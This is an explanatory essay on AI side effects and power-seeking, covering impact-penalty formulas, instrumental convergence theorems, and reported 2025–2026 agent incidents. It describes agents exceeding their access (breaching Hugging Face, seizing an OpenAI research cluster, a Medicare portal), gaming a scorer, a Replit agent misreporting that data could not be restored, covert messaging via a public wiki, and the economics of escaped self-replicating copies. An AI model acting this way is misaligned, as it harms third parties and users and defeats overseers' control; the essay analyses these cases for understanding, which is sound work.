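where R is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the state of the world that results and some baseline state, and λ (lambda) is a weight that sets how much the distance matters.

Suppose the owner wants to spend less on storing the mill's computer records. The system can delete ten years of old maintenance records, which saves €10,000 a year, or move them to slower storage, which saves €8,000. The owner has not mentioned that engineers use these records to work out why furnace linings fail. Scored on savings alone, the system deletes them. Now let deletion count as a change of 5 units and moving the records as a change of 1. With rewards in thousands of euros, the scores are:

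| Plan | R | d | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 | −40 |
| Move the records | 8 | 1 | 7.8 | 7 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the system moves the records instead of deleting them. At 0.2 the penalty is too small to prevent deletion, and at 10 it is so large that the system does nothing. Any weight between 0.5 and 8 gives the sensible result here, but that range depends on the chosen distance measure. If the measure had counted deletion as a change of only 1.5 units, the system would have deleted the records even at λ = 1, because deleting them would have scored 8.5 points and moving them 7.

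The choice of baseline can also cause problems. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work, but the penalty then covers every later change, whoever makes it. Suppose the mill's staff will enter new records over the following week, a change of 4 units, and the system could lock them out, a change of 1 unit. With λ = 1, moving the old records and leaving the staff alone scores 8 − 1 − 4 = 3, while moving the records and locking the staff out scores 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. The penalty therefore gives the system an incentive to stop people from doing their jobs.

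Amodei and colleagues considered a better baseline, the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This baseline includes the staff's new records, so leaving the staff alone scores 7 and locking them out scores 2. But doing nothing is not always harmless. If the system suddenly stopped work halfway through a melt, the steel could solidify and wreck the furnace. Finishing the melt safely would then count as a large change, because the baseline is a wrecked furnace. The paper suggests instead using a routine that people already know to be safe as the baseline, even if it isn't the best one, such as the mill's furnace schedule from last year.

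#### Relative reachability

Later work tried to measure distance in a way that captures why some changes matter more than others. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues measured how easily the agent could still get from its present state to other states. The reachability of state s from state x is

R(x; s) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s, γ is a discount slightly below 1, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. The penalty is the average, over all states, of the reachability lost relative to the baseline. Gains don't count.

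If γ = 0.9 and an engineer needs two steps to open the old records today, the state in which they are open has a reachability of 0.9², or 0.81. Moving the records to slow storage might increase this to five steps, which lowers the reachability to 0.59, a loss of 0.22. Deleting them makes the state unreachable, so its reachability falls to zero and the loss is 0.81. The measure assigns a larger loss to irreversible changes than to inconvenient ones, even if nobody has specified that maintenance records matter.

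The word "stepwise" refers to the baseline. An agent penalized for any difference from a world in which it had never acted might undo its own good work. It could repair a furnace that was about to fail, collect the reward, and then break the furnace again to match the baseline. A stepwise baseline is reset at each moment to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, so it includes the repaired furnace.

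#### Attainable utility preservation

Amodei and colleagues also wanted to discourage agents from entering positions where they could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment, the best-known measure of an agent's influence, turned out to be unsuitable because it measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts off power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not.

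Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed another measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, and penalised any action that changed how well it could achieve them:

score = R − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and a₀ is the baseline action, usually doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and the agent could score 10 on each. If deleting the records lowers one score to 4, the penalty before weighting is 6/20, or 0.3. The penalty is the same if obtaining an administrator's password raises one score to 16. Unlike relative reachability, this method discourages the agent from gaining new abilities as well as losing old ones.

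The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents behaved cautiously and still did their tasks when the auxiliary goals were random. The idea is that an agent that keeps many options open will often keep open the one its designer forgot to mention.

However, these experiments took place in gridworlds, small simulated maps made of squares. In a typical test described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), an agent must go from one place to another without changing the map in a way that the agent cannot reverse. A program can work out which states are reachable on a small map, but no one can do this for a steel mill's suppliers, neighbours and computer systems. For now, the formulas are therefore more useful for explaining the problem than as safeguards to install.

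### Agents that know better

The agents in the gridworld experiments had no information about the world beyond their small maps. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about databases, allergies and noisy factories, and can often explain why a side effect would be bad. For such a system, whether it has this knowledge matters less than whether the knowledge affects its actions halfway through a long task.

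Several recent benchmarks test this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduced OS-BLIND, which runs on an ordinary Ubuntu desktop and gives the agent only harmless instructions. The harm, such as a threat to someone's privacy or to data integrity, becomes apparent while the agent is working. In one example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet refuses an openly harmful instruction but carries out a harmless one that leads to harm.

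*SEAM* (November 2026) makes the hazards harder to see. To spot them, an agent has to combine two facts that are harmless on their own, such as an allergy mentioned on one screen and an ingredient listed on another. A careful human assistant should recognise these hazards, which include medication interactions and risks to children. The paper's conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". The benchmark also measures how often an agent completes a safe version of each task, so an agent cannot get a good result just by refusing to work.

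These benchmarks do not give a single rate of harmful side effects. *SEAM* does not compare its rates of harmful action with those of other benchmarks, because they count different kinds of harm. It compares only how much each agent's behaviour changes when the hazard goes from stated to unstated. The method in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) is even less suited to estimating frequency. It has a language model propose ways a harmless instruction could go wrong, scores each proposal from 0 to 100, and feeds the failures back to get a better one. This search can show that a dangerous case exists, but not how often an ordinary user would run into it.

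Companies mostly describe simpler safeguards than a penalty on change. They restrict what an agent can access, monitor its actions, and ask a person to approve certain steps. For example, OpenAI warns users when an agent is about to open a link that it can't verify as public, because the address might contain information from the conversation. The warning is meant to protect only against this kind of leak.

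Some researchers are still working on penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from attainable utility preservation but allows other ways of scoring an action's impact. Its method adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, while the agent runs, which addresses the problem of choosing it in advance, and offers a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee is only as reliable as the means of recognising those outcomes. In the mill example, it would not cover harm to the villagers' sleep unless someone had thought to count that as an undesirable outcome.

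### A deleted database and altered websites

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

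The deletion was a side effect because the task did not call for it and Lemkin did not want it. But it was also an error that did not help build the application, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem for the 2016 argument, which concerns harm that makes the task easier.

OpenAI's review of its own agents provides better evidence. The company conducted the review after the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 and published its findings in a post on 25 September. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes the post extensively. During training and evaluations, agents had bypassed access controls, used exposed login details, and entered commands into other people's websites. OpenAI was notifying organisations when its models might have impaired an online service. It also described "agent spam", meaning models posting material on outside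 sites, which may alter the sites' contents and leave someone else to clean up.

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This figure is not a count of victims, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public.

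The clearest example of agent spam is DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were working on a web-research benchmark and used the wiki to exchange messages about it. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

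That benchmark's scoring presumably did not depend on the condition of a German wiki, so the wiki was an omitted variable of the kind that Amodei and colleagues described. Filling it with messages helped the agents with the task and brought them no penalty. The score also failed as a proxy, since agents that pass each other answers can score well without doing the research themselves.

Other sites had smaller problems. According to Fortune (2026), agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. The same report describes a researcher linking some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where agents requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times, writing their queries and one user's access key into a publicly readable log. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation behind Wikipedia found unapproved edits by OpenAI's agents, some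 of which tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from elsewhere. The foundation thought the agents might have contributed to disruptions of its sites.

The agents also leaked images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI identified 53 instances in which they had posted these images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). OpenAI said it had worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images.

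Most of this did limited damage. Reuters (2026) described the agents' use of outside websites as closer in some respects to spam than to hacking. The largest known expense may be the review. According to TechSpot, it covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day in computing. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million, far below the roughly $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues stop classing a failure as a deviation. But the owners of these sites had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's training, and some of them had to clean up afterward.

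### Whether ordinary software controls are enough

A sceptic can reasonably say that these are software faults, which companies already know how to handle by limiting what a program can do, keeping backups and paying for any damage. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that the problem is probably "as simple as engineering", according to the newsletter Big Technology. The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI's sloppiness rather than on a rogue agent.

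Restricting permissions would have prevented much of the harm. Replit's agent could not have deleted a live database if it had lacked permission to change it. An incident that Meta disclosed in August 2026 also supports the sceptic. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model altered another company's database during a cybersecurity test, after researchers accidentally gave it live internet access and the name of a real company instead of a fictional one. OpenAI itself has since tightened internet restrictions and separated its research environments.

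But a permitted action can still have consequences that nobody considered. Anyone may visit a university's news page, but at Vanderbilt, being able to read pages also meant being able to write in a public log. The mill's system needs permission to schedule furnaces, and with that permission alone it can keep the village awake. Whoever writes the permissions has to foresee the harmful uses of each one, which is the same difficulty as listing every vase. The mill could require a person to approve every schedule change, but it would then lose much of the benefit of having an agent, and the person might not think of the village either.

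Backups work well against deletion. Lemkin recovered his data, and the researchers who investigated DSEwiki rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history. Backups help much less with effects outside the computer. Restoring a server can't make a stranger forget a private photograph, cancel a contract or bring back the fish in the river. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as a separate skill and introduces a test of 50 scenarios in which an agent has already done some harm and must repair it within 15 or 50 steps. Some scenarios involve security settings, which the agent can correct, but others involve exposed personal data, where it can at best limit the spread.

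Liability works best when the harm is large and the victim knows who caused it. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) connects the company's growing legal risks to the incidents behind its notices. The prospect of lawsuits gives every developer a reason to be careful beforehand. But a teacher with 30 unwanted edits on a chemistry wiki has little to gain from suing. Other victims can't claim compensation until they learn of the harm, which may happen late or never. An agent bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), OpenAI says it can't notify the people whose images its agents posted because its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from linking the anonymised images to them.

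## Acquiring resources and access beyond the task

Apart from side effects, which happen because a system ignores something, a system can cause harm through the things it seeks. To raise the mill's profit, the system might ask the bank for a larger credit line, build up a cash reserve, or get a log-in to a supplier's stock records so that it can order before prices rise. A good human manager would do much the same. The danger is that the system will also collect money, computing power or access without authorisation because they help with the job.

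### Why most goals favour resources

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot designed only to play chess. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, and it can search more moves if it has more computers, so a capable one has a reason to resist shutdown and break into other machines. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning behaviour that appears unless designers counteract it.

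Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and listed five instrumental goals he expected many intelligent agents to share: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources.

Applied to the mill, the argument has four premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal over weeks or months.
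2. More money, computing power or access would help with that goal.
3. The system is capable enough to notice this and find a way to get them.
4. Nothing outweighs the benefit, such as the price, the risk of getting caught or a rule that the system respects.

If all four conditions hold, the system will try to get more resources. Most people accept that a steel mill can use more money, so the dispute is mostly about whether something outweighs that benefit and how much the system would try to get. The attempt could be harmless, such as a request for a slightly larger credit line.

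### What Turner and colleagues proved

The argument was informal until Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and receives a reward that depends on the state.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button leads to outcome A. The right button leads to a room where the agent can choose between outcomes B, C and D. Each outcome has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent, who knows all four rewards, picks the best. It presses the left button only if A has the highest reward, which happens 25% of the time, and presses the right button the other 75%. If the room offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the agent would press the right button 99% of the time.

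Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. In the example, outcome A has a power of ½ and the room has a power of ¾, which is the average of the highest of three random draws.

The result does not depend on drawing rewards evenly between 0 and 1. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only six of these put the 10 on A. The theorem generalises this count. If the options behind one action include a relabelled copy of the options behind another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually leads to a single outcome, while staying on leads to many, so most rearrangements favour staying on.

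The theorem applies to agents that see the whole state of their world and always find the best plan. It also gives equal weight to every arrangement of rewards, whereas developers try to pick particular ones. If they arranged for A's reward to lie between 0.9 and 1 and left the others unchanged, the right button would be best in only about 14% of draws. The result also depends on the agent's patience. Without that restriction on A, if B, C and D took one extra step to reach and the agent valued a reward half as much for each step of delay, the right button would be best in 37.5% of draws instead of 75%.

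Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect planning in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their version covers any decision procedure that someone can redirect by changing its settings, but it still counts possible settings without considering which ones training is likely to produce. Turner also argued in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a network's habits during training, and that the network need not end up pursuing reward.

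### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list by asking which choices a rational system would tend to make if its desires were random. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on the list, including acquiring resources. Buying a second furnace, for example, lets the mill make more kinds of steel but uses cash that could have paid for something else. Gallow concluded that the biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

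His result applies less well to the steel mill, because nobody would choose the mill's goal at random. A system that pursues profit seeks money by definition, but the theorem is then less useful, because anyone who knows the goal can work out directly what would serve it.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, raised five challenges to such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He has also distinguished three claims that are easy to confuse: that power is useful for most goals, that agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The two-button agent seeks power in Turner's sense because it prefers three options to one. But the same mathematics covers both a clerk who wants to keep his job and a general planning a coup, so seeking power in this sense doesn't show how much power an agent would pursue.

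These objections show that the theorem is not evidence that AI systems will try to take over. They don't affect the more modest claim that an agent stuck on a task may look for access it was not supposed to have. To judge that claim, we need to consider the downsides of such an attempt for the agent and what real agents have done.

### When taking beats buying

The reader who proposed the steel mill in 2022 thought that the system would achieve its goal in whatever way took the least effort and risk. Killing everyone would take the most effort, and the attempt would probably get the system destroyed. The reader thought the system might instead take over an iron mine, or even enslave much of humanity to export cheap steel. But the same reasoning counts against enslavement, because a system about as capable as a skilled manager would have almost no chance of subduing a country and would lose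 everything if it failed.

A simple calculation makes the point more precise. Let p be the chance that a seizure succeeds, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it fails. On average the seizure yields pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

p > L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose another firm's scrap, worth €400,000 to the mill, is sitting in a shared depot, and the system could forge an order to release it. If someone discovered the forgery, fines, lawsuits and lost contracts would cost the mill €3.6 million. The forgery pays on average only if its chance of going undetected exceeds 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 0.4), or 90%.

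The system can usually buy scrap instead. If the same amount costs €360,000, buying it brings a safe profit of €40,000. If B is the profit from a lawful purchase, the threshold becomes (L + B) ÷ (G + L), or 91% here. Buying is often the better choice because theft saves the mill only the purchase price, which is small compared with what the mill could lose.

| Situation | Gain from success (€ million) | Loss from failure (€ million) | Chance of success needed |
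|---|---|---|---|
| Forge the order or do nothing | 0.4 | 3.6 | 90% |
| The same scrap is for sale | 0.4 | 3.6 | 91% |
| No scrap is for sale, and an idle furnace costs 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 60% |
| Only this quarter's accounts count | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |

In the third row, an embargo has removed the lawful option, and success also keeps the mill's furnace from sitting idle. In the last row, the fines and lost contracts come after the period over which the owner judges the system, so the system has little reason to take them into account. The owner also pays the fine, so it deters the system only if the system cares about the owner's money or expects the owner to shut it down.

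Repeated theft is harder to justify than a single theft. If each theft has a 95% chance of success, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is about 36%. But the system acts on its own estimate of its chance of success, which may be wrong. If it estimates a 95% chance that the forged order will work when the real chance is 50%, it will go ahead with a plan that loses €1.6 million on average.

Another participant in the 2022 exchange pointed out that a system that expects to lose a fight can gather power until it expects to win. A low chance of success today may therefore lead it to wait rather than obey. This is a fair reply, but a system that waited at the mill would spend years making steel successfully while a bank, an auditor and an owner watched the money. The point matters more in discussions of takeover.

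The calculation also assumes that the system makes every decision by weighing costs and benefits. Most human managers would refuse to forge the order whatever the odds. Developers try to train similar rules into their models, but how reliably they succeed is an empirical question.

### Whether an escaped system could pay its way

Money would matter most to a system that had escaped its developers, because it would have to find computers to run on. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides this problem into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten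 attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

That conclusion is now old. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models have improved considerably since then. However, the tests take place in controlled settings and measure only ability, so a model could pass all of them and never try to escape.

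In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, found no decisive barrier to escaped agents multiplying into the thousands or more. One possible source of income was email fraud against businesses, and METR estimated that 5% of the existing market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At an assumed $2 an hour for an advanced AI chip, $100 million would rent about 5,700 chips for a year.

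Honest work would be a less promising source of income. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run, and law-abiding companies sell the same model's work for $2.20. An escaped copy that spends an extra 50 cents an hour on false identities and replacing closed accounts would lose 30 cents an hour. It could cover its costs only in work that law-abiding companies refuse to do, which is mostly crime, and the police and the victims would then have a reason to look for it. Covering its costs would be easier while the legal supply of equally good AI labour was still small.

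Using someone else's hardware avoids the running costs. In December 2025, the technical paper *Let It Flow* reported that ROME, an Alibaba model for carrying out software tasks, had done this during training. Security alerts from the training servers looked at first like an ordinary break-in. The team then matched the times of the alerts to the model's actions and found that it had diverted some of the servers' processors to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. Hindustan Times describes the behaviour more cautiously, as attempts at mining.

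ROME is striking because it involves both money and computing power, the two resources emphasised in the theory. But the only account is a short passage in the developers' own long paper, and it does not establish what purpose, if any, the agent had for the money. Mining software is common on hijacked servers, and a model trained on a lot of text about computers could have reproduced this pattern without any plan to spend the proceeds.

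### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some of these were impossible because the specified weakness could not give an agent what it needed.

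OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On 8 July one agent with an impossible task set up a message board that others could find. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR and wrote the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

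According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took log-in details and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. One agent changed a private repository, but the change never reached the live product.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to Wijk and colleagues. Russell, among others, has described the breach as an attempt to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they already had the answers. They had read a published description of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check,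 so they could have submitted their answers at the start, and the attack gained them nothing.

The threshold calculation helps explain why they tried. Honest work on an impossible task earns no points, so the value of the lawful alternative is zero. Getting caught scores no worse than failing, so the loss L is also zero. Any chance of success, however small, is then worth taking. The mill's owner would create the same situation by setting an unreachable sales target and never asking how the system tried to meet it.

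OpenAI describes agents that stopped considering what would help them finish their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter post with the same title as the joint investigation, lists shared infrastructure and credentials among the reasons agents gave for joining, although the most common reason was to learn about the scorer. This is close to Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents would acquire resources before they had a specific use for them.

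Some agents, however, read the board, concluded that the activity was unethical, and left. The main model involved was an unreleased one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sold. The tests ran without the company's usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it covers a single test.

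The evidence about motive comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave things out. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they warn that the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues still stand by their conclusions, and the messages that the studied agents sent one another suggest the same motives as their written reasoning.

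### Whether the agents took over OpenAI's computers

In November 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in India that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times. He said the agents that had broken into Hugging Face came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well.

Russell is right that agents gained control of some of OpenAI's computers. On 19 July they obtained full administrator rights over a research cluster, a group of linked machines that supported the virtual computers in which agents work. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also gained access to login details for other internal services and may have exposed a limited part of the infrastructure to internet traffic. Responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and rebuilt the cluster.

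The published accounts describe one research cluster and some connected services, so they do not support "a large part". OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. The technical report attributes the cluster takeover to a separate test run with a different internal model, not to the same agents coming back. That model found and used material that earlier agents had left behind. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue* (2026) gives a more accurate summary, that agents hacked parts of OpenAI's internal systems to cheat on tests or move around more freely.

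Even by OpenAI's account, this part of the incident was serious. Agents had administrator rights over real machines that the company had not meant them to control, and it found out only when a security alert went off. OpenAI has an interest in playing this down, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine it.

### Medicare files and a secret email copy

The agent that got past the restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal reached both public and non-public files, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, as reported in the newsletter Big Technology. He accused OpenAI's agents of hacking the country's universal health insurance system. The newsletter doesn't mention any theft of patients' records. It also doesn't identify the agent's task, so the case is evidence that an agent accessed non-public files, but not of why it did so.

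According to the same newsletter, an OpenAI spokesperson said that agents had used log-in details from the web to obtain data from the US Census Bureau. The newsletter also reports that researchers at Transluce, a group that studies AI behaviour, found an unsuccessful attempt to break into the US Education Department's Office for Civil Rights.

*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. During a training run on 17 October, an internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. When the record of its work grew too long, software replaced the record with a summary. The summary was accurate, but the model started looking for a script about vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed a colleague had reset the computer, and wrote scripts that would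 secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and no email went out. OpenAI's automated monitoring found the case.

The case is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. A secret copy of someone's email is the kind of continuing access that a power-seeking system might want, but it was no help with a fitness document, and it is hard to see how it would have helped with vehicle expenses. The agent seems to have lost track of its task rather than found a clever way to do it. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The case is better evidence that an agent can prepare to take something valuable for no good reason, which the threshold calculation would not predict.

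### Access for one task and a lasting drive for power

During a test, an agent that breaks into a server just to pass can look identical to one with a lasting drive to acquire servers. The second agent, however, would keep what it had taken after the task ended, seek access in jobs that didn't need it, and resist people who tried to stop it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long doubted claims that AI will escape human control, reviewed the incidents with this difference in mind. The Indian Express reports that they have revised some of their views, because companies neglected basic controls more than they had expected and agents became better at exploiting weak ones. But they point out that the agents were still working on assigned tasks, that people could intervene, and that there is little evidence so far of agents with persistent goals of their own.

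Incidents at other companies mostly fit this description. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* notes that Google and Anthropic, like Meta, traced theirs to test environments that were accidentally connected to the internet. According to Big Technology, Google said that its Gemini models stopped once they recognised that their targets were real, which a system trying to collect access would have had no reason to do.

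Larger incident counts do not settle the question. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. But an agent can overreach and lie about it just to finish a single task. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That count doesn't separate the two kinds of motive either. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups to which OpenAI has since promised access, may provide a more direct test. It will examine whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.

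Narayanan and Kapoor's view is the best reading of the evidence so far, but the distinction between seeking resources for one task and having a lasting drive to acquire them is less firm than it sounds, because access can outlast the agent that obtained it. The model that took over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July used material from earlier agents, which need not have planned for a successor.

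Training can also make a tactic habitual. In May, an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on files it could not open tried to break out of its restrictions to reach them. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model behind the breach, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI took the agents' first message board offline on 5 July. By 8 July agents had built another, and OpenAI notes in its technical report that the model behind these agents had been in training while the first board existed.

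A system could do all of this without wanting power for its own sake. If extra access has helped in thousands of training tasks, a system may learn to collect it before checking whether the present task needs it. At the mill, such a system might save every supplier's password it came across in case one was useful later, and the owner would have no reason to notice until the system used one.

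## Many copies of one system at work

The mill's system is a copy of a trained model, and the company that trained it may also run copies for the mill's competitors, its scrap dealers and its bank. A fault in the model, such as a tendency to save every supplier's password, would then be present in every copy, whereas one purchasing manager with the same habit would cause only a local problem. The copies would also have to deal with one another.

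### Why a trained model arrives with a workforce

Language models read and write in tokens, fragments averaging about three-quarters of a word. To write one token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of the internal numbers it uses. Learning from a token takes only about three times as many operations, two per number to predict the token and four to work out how the number should change. Training takes a lot of computation because developers use trillions of tokens, far more than any one copy will write.

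Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens. With the same amount of computation, the model could write 60 trillion tokens. This ratio holds for any model size, because the computation per token grows in proportion to size in both training and writing. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 60 million in a year of 250 working days. The computation used for training could therefore produce as many tokens as a person thinks in about a million working years. The developer still has the chips when training ends and can use them to run the model.

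A more direct formula leaves out tokens:

N = C ÷ (c × T)

Here N is the number of copies that could run for a year, C is the number of operations used in training, c is the number of operations one copy needs per second, and T is the number of seconds in a year, about 31.5 million.

Karnofsky claimed in Cold Takes that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, using the same amount of computing power as training took. In his footnotes, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. That gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 317 million years. This is enough to run 317 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

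Karnofsky was imagining a system built around 2036. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This was the largest training run Epoch AI knew of when it compiled the figure.

| Training run | Operations in training | Operations per second per copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumption | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
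| Grok 4, with a cheaper copy | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |

Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies therefore depends on a training run 2,000 times as large as Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 2,000-fold increase would take nearly five years. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the figures for their 2026 models, so outsiders cannot simply add those models to the table.

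The number of operations each copy needs is also uncertain, partly because models often reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, whereas a person thinks the equivalent of roughly 30,000 tokens in that time. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, a copy that kept pace with the person would need between about 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a 60-fold range that includes both assumptions in the table.

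Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes chips achieve 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed when running a model. If they reached 40% during training and 10% when running the model, the developer could run only a quarter as many copies as the formula gives.

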